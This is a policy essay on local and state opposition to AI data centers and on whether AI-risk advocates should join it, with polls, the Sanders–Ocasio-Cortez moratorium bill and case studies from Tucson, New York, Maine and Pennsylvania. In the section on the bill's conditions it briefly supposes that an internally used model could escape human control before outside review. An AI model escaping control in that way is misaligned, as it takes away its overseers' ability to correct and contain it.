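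Distrust weakens every offer, because a promise to cover all grid costs will do little to reassure a household that expects the company to break it. Fortune (2025) describes the backlash as largely "a trust problem". It quotes an Indiana consumer advocate who complained that a state law meant to make data centers pay most of their costs left other ratepayers with nearly 40 percent of the bill the first time it was used. When Global Strategy Group asked voters whom they trusted to look out for them on new data centers, distrust exceeded trust by 27 points for AI companies and by 18 for utilities. Trust exceeded distrust by 11 points for local elected officials, so an offer may be more convincing if a county negotiates and enforces it.

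The offers also do little to address fears about job losses. Sixty percent of voters in the Rainey Center's poll thought AI would destroy jobs, against 19 percent who thought it would create them, and arguments to the contrary made little difference. Construction work at a data center may help local electricians, but it will not reassure people who expect AI to replace them.

### Conditions or a halt

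Several organizations have stated terms that a developer or legislature could meet. The Virginia League of Conservation Voters wants the governor to stop issuing permits "until lawmakers enact reasonable and meaningful standards and controls", as Chris Graham reports in the Augusta Free Press. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants regulators to charge connection costs to the customer that causes them. Climate Power's pollster advises politicians to push for data centers that run on wind and solar. Sarah Hunt, who leads the Rainey Center, goes further and says people are only "opposed to paying for them on their power bill", though her own center's findings on land and jobs suggest this is too simple.

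The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, has a toolkit for campaigners that is "primarily geared toward stopping, slowing, and restricting rampant data center development". The toolkit includes weaker protections for places where a ban is not feasible, and its proposed national moratorium would last only until public protections are in place. But the institute also says that rules on water, energy or air quality can be used to restrict data centers as well as to limit their effects. A developer who meets such a rule may therefore not satisfy everyone who campaigned for it.

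Public Citizen, Greenpeace USA and the Center for Biological Diversity are among the organizations that endorsed the toolkit's state and local proposals. The endorsers don't all support the same measures. The Piedmont Environmental Council in Virginia supported all the local measures but only some of the state ones, among them moratoriums and ratepayer protections.

Food & Water Watch (2026), which now campaigns under the slogan "No New Data Centers!", dismisses the industry's clean-power plans as projects "purportedly in the works". Schlossberg, a campaigner in Virginia, rejects the idea that opponents would accept a data center built somewhere else. She calls herself a "NOTE", for "Not Over There, Either", according to Sierra Club's *The Fight Over Data Centers*. Cleaner cooling or a different site would not address her objection, because she doubts that the uses of AI justify the damage.

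Many voters support both conditions on data centers and a halt to building them. In Climate Power's poll, 76 percent supported making data centers pay the full cost of the energy and grid equipment they need. In Heatmap's May survey of 4,118 registered voters, a majority supported a nationwide halt to new construction, including 66 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans. The two shares add up to more than 126 percent, so if both polls are accurate, at least a quarter of voters support both policies.

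Those voters may see a halt as a way to get better terms. They may also not have thought the choice through. Caltech researchers asked about national, state and county bans and found that some respondents did not realize a national ban would also stop a data center in their own county. Support for a temporary halt is therefore a poor guide to how many people would want it to continue once strong rules were in place.

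November's local votes are a firmer test of opinion, since voters were making real decisions. Lundry counts 47 measures, of which the side that wanted restrictions won 46; MacCarthy and Klaus count only 41 measures. Bans on data centers of any size won an average of 78 percent of the vote. In Perry, Ohio, 87 percent voted to require a very large data center to post a bond before it could get a tax break. Perry's voters clearly liked the condition, but they were not choosing between it and a ban.

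### Project Blue in Tucson

Project Blue was a large data center proposed for land just outside Tucson, Arizona, with Amazon as its intended user. Tucson is in a desert, and residents objected strongly to the water the cooling system would need. The developer changed its cooling plan in response, but residents had also objected to the secrecy around the proposal and to the amount of electricity the data center would use.

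In August 2025 the city council refused to annex the site, a step that would have let the project use the city's water. The city then adopted rules for large water users, which AI Now says the outcry over Project Blue made possible. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, continued without the city and replaced evaporative cooling with a closed-loop system cooled by air. Amazon left the project, a decision Clark and Halsey attribute to local concerns about cooling.

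The new design addressed the complaint about water but did not end the opposition. Campaigners turned to the site's electricity supply and fought its agreement with the local utility, Tucson Electric Power. State regulators approved the agreement in December 2025. The new design also gave campaigners more reason to worry about power, because air cooling uses more of it. Some residents who cared only about water may have dropped out, but enough people had other objections to keep the campaign going.

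The developer's decision to go ahead after the council said no also became a grievance. AI Now cites it as evidence that communities need stronger protections than a council vote. A better cooling system does not address that complaint.

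## Why some AI-risk advocates join data center opponents and others refuse

AI-risk advocates disagree about whether to join campaigns against data centers like Tucson's. They object to data centers because of the risks of AI, which no electricity tariff or cooling system can remove. Their disagreement is mostly about tactics, especially whether blocking construction helps bring about limits on AI.

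### What AI-risk advocates want

Some AI-risk advocates want governments to test powerful models before companies release them. Others want a legal limit on how capable models may become, or an international agreement to pause AI development. In 2023 more than 1,000 executives, scientists and others asked AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have since called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

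Frontier models depend on data centers, though none of these demands is about buildings. A company can copy software to another country, but it can't hide or quickly move a campus that draws a gigawatt. Masley thinks anyone who wants to govern AI is lucky that frontier training needs only a few enormous sites. Data centers are also one of the few parts of the industry that a county board can vote on, and three-quarters of voters would oppose one near their home. In much of the country, an advocate who wants to slow AI can find an existing campaign against data centers.

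### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The federal moratorium bill is an attempt to combine the two causes. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes it as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats.

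The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including work already under way. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or that pipe liquid coolant to the computers' components.

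The bill's ban on upgrades could matter as much as its ban on construction. If the bill banned only new buildings, companies could keep adding computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones in buildings they already own. The upgrade ban might prevent this, because the bill counts server racks as part of a data center. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading", so regulators or courts would have to decide whether replacing chips counts.

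The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that meet three groups of conditions:

- **AI products:** The federal government reviews and approves them before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- **Workers:** Policies prevent AI from displacing people from their jobs, and the public shares the wealth that AI companies generate.
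- **Data centers:** New sites do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. Affected communities can approve or reject them, governments do not subsidize them, and they create union jobs.

One of the laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of these conditions, so their force would be mainly political.

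The first condition has a serious gap for someone who fears losing control of AI. The government would review products before release, so a company could still train a model and use it internally without approval. The model could escape human control before anyone outside the company had used it.

From the day it became law, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. Sanders's office says this would stop a global race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". Comparable laws would have to cover jobs and the environment as well as AI safety, so the ban would probably apply to almost every country at first, including US allies. The bill does not lift the ban when the moratorium ends.

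When Sanders introduced the bill, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026) called it "all but certain to fail". Its prospects have improved somewhat. After Republicans lost their Senate majority in the November midterms, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, urged his party to act on AI before handing over power, and his plans included a data center moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Sanders told Democrats they "must deliver" one. In August, however, likely Democratic presidential candidates largely avoided questions about Sanders's proposed pause, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

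### The case for joining

The simplest argument for an alliance is that data center opponents far outnumber AI-risk advocates. The largest AI safety protest in US history, in San Francisco in March 2026, drew 200 people, and earlier ones had drawn about 25. Hundreds of people came to a single planning meeting in September 2025 in Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents. More than 100 spoke against a billion-dollar data center reportedly meant for Meta, and the meeting ran past 2 a.m. Understanding AI, which describes both events, reports that the township then passed a six-month moratorium and that the developer withdrew.

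Another argument is that a halt would give the public bargaining power. Astra Taylor, an organizer who co-founded the Debt Collective, a debtors' union, made this case with Saul Levin in The Guardian. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, she says that democratic control of AI requires leverage, which people without millions of dollars or a direct line to the president can get only through protest and disruption. Data centers give them a local "chokepoint". Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) also presents a moratorium as a way to force democratic control of AI rather than an end in itself.

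Taylor and Levin were answering Holly Buck, an environmental scholar at the University at Buffalo. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), Buck argues that a moratorium would not create democratic control, and she expects that it would concentrate wealth further and push environmental harm into countries with weaker rules. She would rather regulate AI as a public utility. Taylor likes the idea of democratic governance but doubts that anyone will get it by asking.

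Taylor is right that a developer facing a costly delay has a reason to bargain. But while a county can trade its approval for a quieter building or a larger tax payment, it can't trade it for a federal law on frontier models. Only Congress can offer the industry that bargain directly, although several large states acting together might push companies to ask for one.

David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, expects local fights to work less directly. In *The data center bankshot*, he says data centers' energy use would not make his list of the ten worst things about AI, but he supports the campaigns anyway. He reasons that local opposition slows construction, which makes it harder for companies to keep up the stream of launches and predictions that attracts investors. He expects the financial bubble to then burst, the industry's leaders to lose political power, and the public to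 get more say over the technology. He compares this to using copyright law to remove a fake pornographic image, which often works better than complaining about the harm itself.

Karpf is not an AI-risk advocate, and he treats much of what AI companies say about the future as salesmanship. A crash could still suit people who fear advanced AI, because companies would have less money for training. But it is doubtful that local opposition would cause a crash, since construction has reached a record despite the canceled projects.

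Local fights could also introduce people to the wider question of AI risk. A reader commenting on Asterisk's critique of the Sanders bill defended the bill on these grounds. People who worry about pollution or jobs may listen to a warning about AI if it comes from someone who takes their concerns seriously. The reader pointed to the campaign for more housing, which unites developers, free-market economists and socialists, some of whom detest one another.

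Some AI-risk advocates would put their warning into local law. A county that bans data centers could add a clause barring companies from offering untested AI models to its residents. Companies would probably challenge the clause in court, since counties have little authority over AI models, but by then commissioners and voters would have had to discuss what an untested model is. A ballot measure could start the same discussion even if it lost. AI-risk advocates would lose very little by trying this, but their allies could lose more, because a legally weak clause gives a developer another reason to sue over the whole ban.

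### The case for staying out

Masley has made the fullest case against an alliance from within the AI safety movement. He considers the data center backlash neutral to somewhat negative for AI safety, though he stresses that he isn't confident. He believes most opponents object to the buildings and not to AI, which would make them unlikely to go on to demand limits on models. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) interprets the opposition as an expression of anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. That would make opponents more promising allies than Masley suggests, though worrying about jobs is still very different from worrying about losing control of AI.

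He also worries that a moratorium could replace model regulation. He imagines one candidate who wants strict rules to prevent AI catastrophes and another who wants to ban data centers, and suspects that voters would see the second as tougher on AI. Politicians who back a ban get credit for doing something about AI, and voters may then think a second law to regulate frontier models is unnecessary.

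Senators' positions give some support to both sides. After visiting the site of a planned OpenAI data center in August, Senator Raphael Warnock called for a statewide moratorium in Georgia. Newsweek reports that he would lift it for projects that do not pollute, raise electricity or water bills, or rely on secret agreements and sweetheart deals. None of these conditions concerns the AI itself, so his proposal closely fits Masley's fear. But for two other senators, a moratorium has not replaced concern about the models. Hawley, who wants a national moratorium, has also opened an investigation into OpenAI and pressed experts about who is liable when AI agents "go rogue". Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to ask them to pause AI development itself, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026).

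Masley also worries that the campaigns may lead people who see data centers as a waste of resources to conclude that AI is useless, leaving them with little patience for warnings that it could become too powerful. This conflict already exists on the left. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk had been "alienating" to some people in the labor movement. Masley argues that AI-risk advocates would also lose credibility if they repeated false claims about data centers' water use, though he says he knows of no AI safety group that has done so.

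Another objection is that a ban might barely slow AI. Narayanan estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay progress by only hours. If he is right, AI-risk advocates would gain very little for their effort. Masley adds that local bans could make AI harder to govern by pushing training to countries where US regulators have no power, or by encouraging companies to divide it among smaller buildings that are harder to find.

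In Asterisk, Nat Purser of the technology policy group Public Knowledge calls the Sanders bill a "double-bank shot" because it restricts data centers to limit computing power, and limits computing power to limit what AI can do. Both steps could fail. Data centers could be built abroad instead, and Purser cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. Researchers could also keep improving their methods even if total computing power stopped growing.

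Because of those improvements, some AI-risk advocates worry about what would happen when a moratorium ended. If methods improved for two years while construction stopped, companies could then apply the better methods to a sudden supply of new chips. Capabilities might jump, leaving less time to notice problems than steady growth would. A pause would be less dangerous and much more useful if researchers and governments used it to work on testing and control, but a ban on construction doesn't ensure that they will.

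Purser would regulate AI directly. She suggests a well-funded federal institute with the power to evaluate frontier models, stronger export controls on chips, and legal protection for employees who report dangers. These measures fit the aims of AI-risk advocates much better than a building ban does. Taylor's argument still applies, though, because Congress could have passed them at any time and hasn't. When Sanders introduced the bill, he similarly complained that Congress had done "virtually nothing" to control AI.

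### What the bill does and doesn't answer

Purser calls the bill's conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and notes that Sanders's statement on the bill began with the environment and electricity costs and addressed AI safety last. The bill's own findings, by contrast, open with warnings of catastrophe from unchecked AI, followed by calls from experts and company leaders for regulation and pauses. They mention electricity once and never mention water.

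Even so, extinction is a small part of those findings. Of the ten examples of warnings, six are at least partly about jobs. Only one, Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", gives a probability of extinction. The sponsors' emphasis has also varied. Sanders's announcement in March listed threats to "the future of humanity", while the June announcement from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez listed threats to "long-term economic and social stability". The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) kept the March wording.

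The bill's export controls are a stronger answer to the critics. Masley says he could be wrong mainly if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls that limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks that combination might be good policy, and the bill contains both parts. His argument against an alliance therefore applies mostly to local and state bans, though he also doubts that Congress will ever pass a national one.

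Purser's objection to the export controls is harder to answer. A country could have the world's strictest AI safety laws and still lose access to American chips because it lacks rules on job displacement or union labor. She adds that such controls eventually encourage countries like China to develop their own chips. An international pause would need willing partners, and a chip embargo over labor standards is a poor way to gain their cooperation. If the bill required only comparable AI safety laws, its export controls would fit the aims of AI-risk advocates much better.

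The critics also fear that a moratorium will turn AI safety into a left-wing cause, which would make it harder to pass laws that need votes from both parties. The list of House cosponsors supports this concern. But Hawley now wants a national halt, and his fellow Republican Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would "certainly support" local ones. Marshall objects to data centers' electricity demand and tax breaks, however, so his support may help data center opponents more than AI-risk advocates.

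### How joint action has gone

The San Francisco march was on March 21, 2026, four days before Sanders introduced his bill, and its organizers were delighted to have him on their side. But it wasn't a joint protest with data center opponents. Its main organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he wanted to reach Anthropic's employees rather than attract the largest possible crowd. He therefore called for a pause that would apply only if other companies paused too, which he thought the employees could support.

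Trazzi had tried this approach before. In September 2025 he and another protester went on a hunger strike for two and a half weeks outside the office of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab. Four months later a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every company joined, and he replied, "I think so." The Sanders bill now cites his position among its findings. The hunger strike may not have influenced his answer, but it shows that advocates can press for a pause without opposing a data center.

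A London march on February 28 was closer to a real alliance. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, organized it with Pull the Plug, a left-leaning group. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who attended because he fears AI could wipe out humanity, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb". He heard a general attack on large technology companies, which he did not want to support, and felt that Pull the Plug was not cooperating. This is only one marcher's account, and others may have been happier.

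A more successful alliance has formed around AI policy. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, helped bring together supporters of a declaration with principles such as "Keeping Humans In Charge". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), those who endorsed it include Sanders, the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, labor unions and a conservative think tank. They don't all share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears, but they could all accept principles this broad, which is much easier than agreeing on a law.

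Elections have caused more conflict. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina in March, Sanders backed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. The Nation (2026) reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC, which is funded by Anthropic, spent more than $1.6 million supporting Foushee in the final week. She narrowly won. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

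The two camps have also supported the same candidate. In Manhattan, a political group linked to Sanders endorsed Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law (The New York Sun, *Bernie Sanders's Outside Group Endorses Pro-AI Safety Candidate*). An AI industry committee spent millions to keep Bores out of Congress and apparently succeeded. Some people on the left still wanted more than his law, which The New Republic calls "comparatively weak".

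Jobs and Democracy PAC is tied to Public First Action, an AI safety group unrelated to the polling firm Public First. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs it. By June 2026 it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic supports AI regulation but also needs data centers. A campaigner who distrusts every AI company could reasonably ask whether a group with that donor would ever back a moratorium.

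Carson has nevertheless used the moratorium bill as a threat, without endorsing it. In March the White House proposed limited federal rules on AI that would have stopped states from passing their own. Carson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this strategy was risky because if it failed, "plan B is Bernie at the moment." An AI-risk group can use that threat to make its own proposals look moderate without joining any data center campaign, but only if enough other people join for politicians to take a moratorium seriously.

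## What happens to the alliance when developers concede

Residents and AI-risk advocates can both gain from delaying a data center, but only the residents gain from a sound wall or a lower electricity bill. A developer can therefore satisfy the residents and ignore the AI-risk advocates, who have too few votes to delay anything by themselves.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a company wants to build a data center to train AI models. A residents' group wants protection from noise, water shortages and higher bills. An AI-risk group wants limits on the models, such as a requirement that each one pass outside tests before the company trains a larger one. Only the residents have enough support on the county board to delay the project.

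In millions of dollars, a delay would cost the company 100, the residents' demands would cost 10, and limits on models would cost 60:

| What happens | Cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Nobody settles, and the project opens late | 100 |
| The company meets both groups' demands | 70 |
| The company meets only the residents' demands, and they leave | 10 |

If the groups stick together, the company should give in to both, because 70 is less than 100. But it does much better by offering the residents everything they asked for and the AI-risk group nothing. The residents have no reason to refuse, since the larger deal would give them the same protections and they risk ending up with none if they hold out for it. Once they leave the alliance, nobody can delay the project, so the company has no reason to accept limits on its models.

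Concessions are less of a bargain in practice. For the one-gigawatt site priced earlier, the whole package cost about two-thirds as much as a one-year delay. A developer would try to lower that cost, but it would still prefer to negotiate only with the residents.

The residents may hold out if they also fear AI. Say their own protections are worth 20 to them. They think there is a 50 percent chance that the company will accept the larger deal, and that otherwise it will find a way to build without conceding anything. If limits on models are worth v to them, they should hold out only when:

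0.5 × (20 + v) > 20

So v has to be more than 20, which means the residents must care about AI more than about their own bills, water and sleep. If they thought the chance was 80 percent, v would need to be only 5. The company can also improve its offer, because avoiding the limits saves it 60. It could add a park and a fire station and still gain.

Distrust can keep residents in the opposition too. If they think the company has only a 40 percent chance of keeping its promises, the offer is worth 8 to them, and they may prefer another year without the data center. A bond or a binding contract could raise their confidence to 90 percent and the offer's value to 18. Distrust also gives them no reason to want limits on models, since they would expect the company to break a promise to limit models too.

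A law could rule out a separate deal by banning construction until the company meets both groups' demands. The company would then pay 70 to avoid losing 100. But it would still have a strong motive to get the law changed, because removing the limits would save it 60. It could therefore offer the residents far more than they first asked for in return for supporting an amendment. If the limits cost 95 instead of 60, meeting both groups' demands would cost 105, and the company would accept the delay.

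### Three ways to keep partners

The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would halt data center construction until Congress acts on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Tying these demands together attracts supporters of each one, but also opponents. A senator willing to make data centers pay for power lines may balk at letting the government approve AI products. Many developers also rent their buildings to AI companies, so they could not promise limits on their tenants' models.

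Congress can also address one demand without the others. The House did this when it passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417 to 3. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill, calling it little more than political messaging, according to National Journal's *Democrats block Ratepayer Protection Act, leaving data-center policy uncertain* (2026). About two months later, Congress passed a stronger law on grid costs. Holding out got ratepayers a better deal, but the law's main provisions are about energy, and AI-risk advocates gained nothing from it.

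AI-risk advocates could also keep their partners by seeking enforceable concessions that take years to verify. AEP Ohio's tariff binds data centers for 12 years, and households in PJM's region will wait years to see any effect on capacity prices. A residents' group that has to check bills and water meters every year has a reason to keep its members and lawyers. Advocates could then work with the group again when the company applied to expand.

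This approach has a serious flaw for AI-risk advocates, who lose the delay they wanted because construction starts as soon as the parties sign. Their partners then spend the next decade monitoring water use. Enforcement also makes the company's offer more credible, which gives residents more reason to accept it.

AI-risk advocates could instead persuade their partners to care about advanced AI. They would have some existing support, since 68 percent of people in the Annenberg survey wanted more regulation of AI. But people can want regulation and still be unwilling to give up a good settlement for it. Persuasion is also slow, and a developer facing a vote can make an offer within days.

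Seattle's city council unanimously passed a one-year data center moratorium in June 2026, after residents sent it more than 96,000 emails. In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center backlash that’s uniting America*, Raj Mirpuri, a machine learning researcher who helped organize the campaign, listed the rules he wanted: "transparency, energy and water protections, and community benefits". His list leaves out the dangers of AI even though he works on it, so homeowners worried about their bills are unlikely to demand rules on those dangers.

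### Older alliances

In "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance in which neither side had to persuade the other to share its reasons. Baptists disapproved of drinking, so they supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers liked the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a moral argument they could repeat in public.

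That alliance was stable because neither partner would have settled for less than a closed store. A moratorium likewise serves both residents and AI-risk advocates, but a tariff or a different site could also give most residents what they want. Campaigners like Schlossberg in Virginia, who opposes data centers everywhere, are more reliable partners for the advocates because nothing short of a halt would satisfy them.

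For *Putting Social Movements in Their Place* (2012), the sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet selected 20 American communities that faced proposals for risky energy projects, whether or not anyone had protested. They found much less opposition than studies of famous movements would suggest. Only a few fights, all over liquefied natural gas terminals, grew into regional movements.

Opposition to data centers has already spread further than that. Campaigners count 13 Indiana counties with moratoriums and 25 local and tribal governments in North Carolina with similar policies, Waging Nonviolence reports. But these counts include only places that acted, and McAdam and Boudet's main warning was that such places are easy to notice and may not be typical. A movement can also spread without taking up a new cause, as when opponents of one gas terminal come to oppose every terminal on the coast.

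New York's experience with fracking, a way of extracting gas from rock, is more encouraging for people who want a long halt. The state held back permits from 2008 while it reviewed the environmental effects. The pause did not satisfy opponents. It gave them time to organize, and they kept campaigning until Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a ban in 2014.

Developers have also divided communities with benefits agreements, contracts that promise local groups jobs, housing or money. In 2005 Forest City Ratner signed one with eight groups in Brooklyn over Atlantic Yards, its plan for a basketball arena and apartment towers. ACORN, which organized low-income tenants, won a promise that half the rental apartments would be affordable, and campaigned for the project. Develop Don't Destroy Brooklyn, the main opposition group, objected to the project's size and to the seizure of homes for it, and lost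 after years in court. The arena opened in 2012, but much of the affordable housing came years late.

Atlantic Yards is an imperfect test because several of the groups that signed had never opposed the project. Still, the developer only needed enough local supporters for politicians to say that the community was divided, and it could get those without converting its opponents.

### New York's pause and the stricter bill

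New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. The Senate voted 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Advocates had wanted a three-year ban. WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the one-year version a compromise.

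Governor Kathy Hochul left the bill unsigned and acted on her own. Her executive order of July 14 paused state environmental permits for large data centers, except where the state had already judged an application complete. Towns can still issue local permits. The differences between her order and the bill are clear from DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) and the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026):

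| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Length of the pause | Until the state completes an environmental review | One year |
| Electricity costs | Regulators consider a fund that data centers would pay into | A separate class of rates |
| Host communities | Guidance for towns that negotiate benefits | Large data centers must invest locally |

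The bill would also require data centers to get a growing share of their energy from renewable sources, starting at a third in 2030, News From The States reports.

The pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service submits its final review and findings. Hochul said this would take up to a year, but her order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026). The review must cover energy, water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities (ISOC LIVE, *New York State E.O. 62*). Officials could complete it and approve every data center in the queue without considering what the computers would be used for.

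Opponents accepted the pause but kept asking for more. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch welcomed it but hoped to extend it to nearly the three years his group had first proposed (Inside Climate News, *New York Becomes First State in the Nation*). Assemblymember Anna Kelles called the order "a step in the right direction" and urged Hochul to sign the broader data center bill as well (Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*). Lawmakers and environmental groups were still lobbying two weeks later (French, 2026, *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules*). About 200 people then rallied for the bill in Lansing (*Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026).

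They were still rallying on December 2, when the bill was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Once she receives it, she has 10 days to sign it, veto it or sign it on condition that lawmakers agree to changes (Greenberg Traurig, *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*).

The order doesn't seem to have shrunk the organized opposition, but it is hard to argue that it increased the demands. Food & Water Watch had always wanted three years, and the legislature had passed its bill before Hochul acted. Some groups also sounded closer to satisfied. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund described the order as a step toward a "clear set of rules" for the whole state, which many developers could accept.

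AI risk appears in neither the order nor the main terms of the bill. Both exempt Empire AI, a state-supported research consortium, so neither treats AI research as the problem. The omission of AI risk is more surprising in the bill, because PRIA's *Enacts the responsible data center development act* lists Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, among the cosponsors. Bores may have seen no need to repeat a law he had already passed, but his support shows that a lawmaker who worries about both AI risk and data centers can keep them in separate bills.

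Even a three-year pause in New York would do little to slow AI. Inside Climate News reports that the New York and New Jersey market had 657 megawatts of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, about 6 percent of Virginia's total.

### Maine's veto

Support for a developer in one town was enough to stop a statewide pause in Maine. In April 2026, the legislature voted to halt permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 1, 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill. In her veto letter (State of Maine, 2026), she called a moratorium "appropriate" and said she would have signed one that exempted a $550 million project in the town of Jay.

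Jay lost its paper mill in 2023. The developer planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. Mills said this would avoid the harms that worried the legislature, including higher bills. She expected more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce wrote to her in support.

The developer had encouraged some of that support by asking for local letters that would give Mills "cover" for a veto, according to emails described in *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026). The letters may still have been sincere, since a town that has lost its main employer has good reason to want a new one. As in Brooklyn, the developer had found local allies and did not need to win over its opponents.

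The House voted 72 to 65 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. Mills offered opponents a smaller concession the same day by creating an advisory council to recommend ways to protect ratepayers and the environment, according to the State of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*.

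The opposition then spread to other towns. At least eight, from Wells to Wiscasset, have adopted their own restrictions (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). Dover-Foxcroft, a conservative town, considered a six-month ban even though a developer was unlikely to build there (O'Connor, 2026, *Why this conservative Maine town is trying to ban data centers*).

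Jay's project may now be less secure than it looked in April. Its owner applied for state permits in November, and a day later Hannah Pingree, who will succeed Mills as governor, said the town should not be a "testing ground" (Valigra (2026), in *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*).

Senator Nicole Grohoski has resubmitted the moratorium, again with an end date of November 1, 2027. She wants it to take effect immediately, which requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. April's bill passed with 56 percent of the vote in the House and 62 percent in the Senate. Without a two-thirds vote, a new law in Maine takes effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns. If lawmakers adjourned in mid-June, the pause would last about seven weeks.

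Opponents in Maine are asking for somewhat more than they were in April. Sophie Warren, a newly elected state senator, is preparing a second bill to protect ratepayers, water and land and to require good jobs. In early December Mills's state council recommended removing several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*), and this seems to have given opponents new demands.

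Grohoski and Warren have announced no demands about AI risk, even though Grohoski served on the state's AI task force. Some supporters of the pause would also be satisfied once Maine had good rules. Sarah Woodbury of Maine Conservation Voters said that "hitting pause gives Maine a chance to get things right". A pause that ends when Maine has good rules on water and utility bills would not limit AI models.

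### Pennsylvania's conditions

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania at first supported data centers. In 2025 he boasted that Amazon's $20 billion plan was the largest private investment in the state's history. By August 2026 his Republican opponent was campaigning to halt data center development, and Shapiro signed an executive order that set strict requirements for developers.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the requirements cover energy costs, community engagement, jobs, transparency and environmental protection, and that towns get more say over what developers build. The requirements do not include limits on AI models. Shapiro also criticized "predatory developers" who he said were bullying local officials. Cheap power and low-water cooling would not address that complaint.

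In New York and Maine, opponents kept campaigning after a governor gave them part of what they wanted. In Pennsylvania, a rival candidate was already promising voters a halt, and Shapiro offered conditions as the moderate alternative. His order may have satisfied some of those voters, but its effect is hard to separate from the election's. The case does suggest that the threat of a halt can get residents better terms.

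AI companies are also trying to meet local demands directly. "You have to answer the mail on issues like electricity and water," OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Axios. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centers. By Cleanview's estimate, a one-gigawatt site makes about that much revenue in a month. Teachers and firefighters haven't led the opposition, but a county board will listen to them, much as Mills listened to Jay.

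### Other allies for AI-risk advocates

If residents and climate groups settled with developers, AI-risk advocates would lose their best chance of delaying construction. They would lose little help with AI laws, because the main proposals in all three states left out AI risk.

They have won such laws before without help from data center opponents. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, in June 2025, six months before Food & Water Watch sent its first national letter. California enacted a similar law, SB 53, that autumn.

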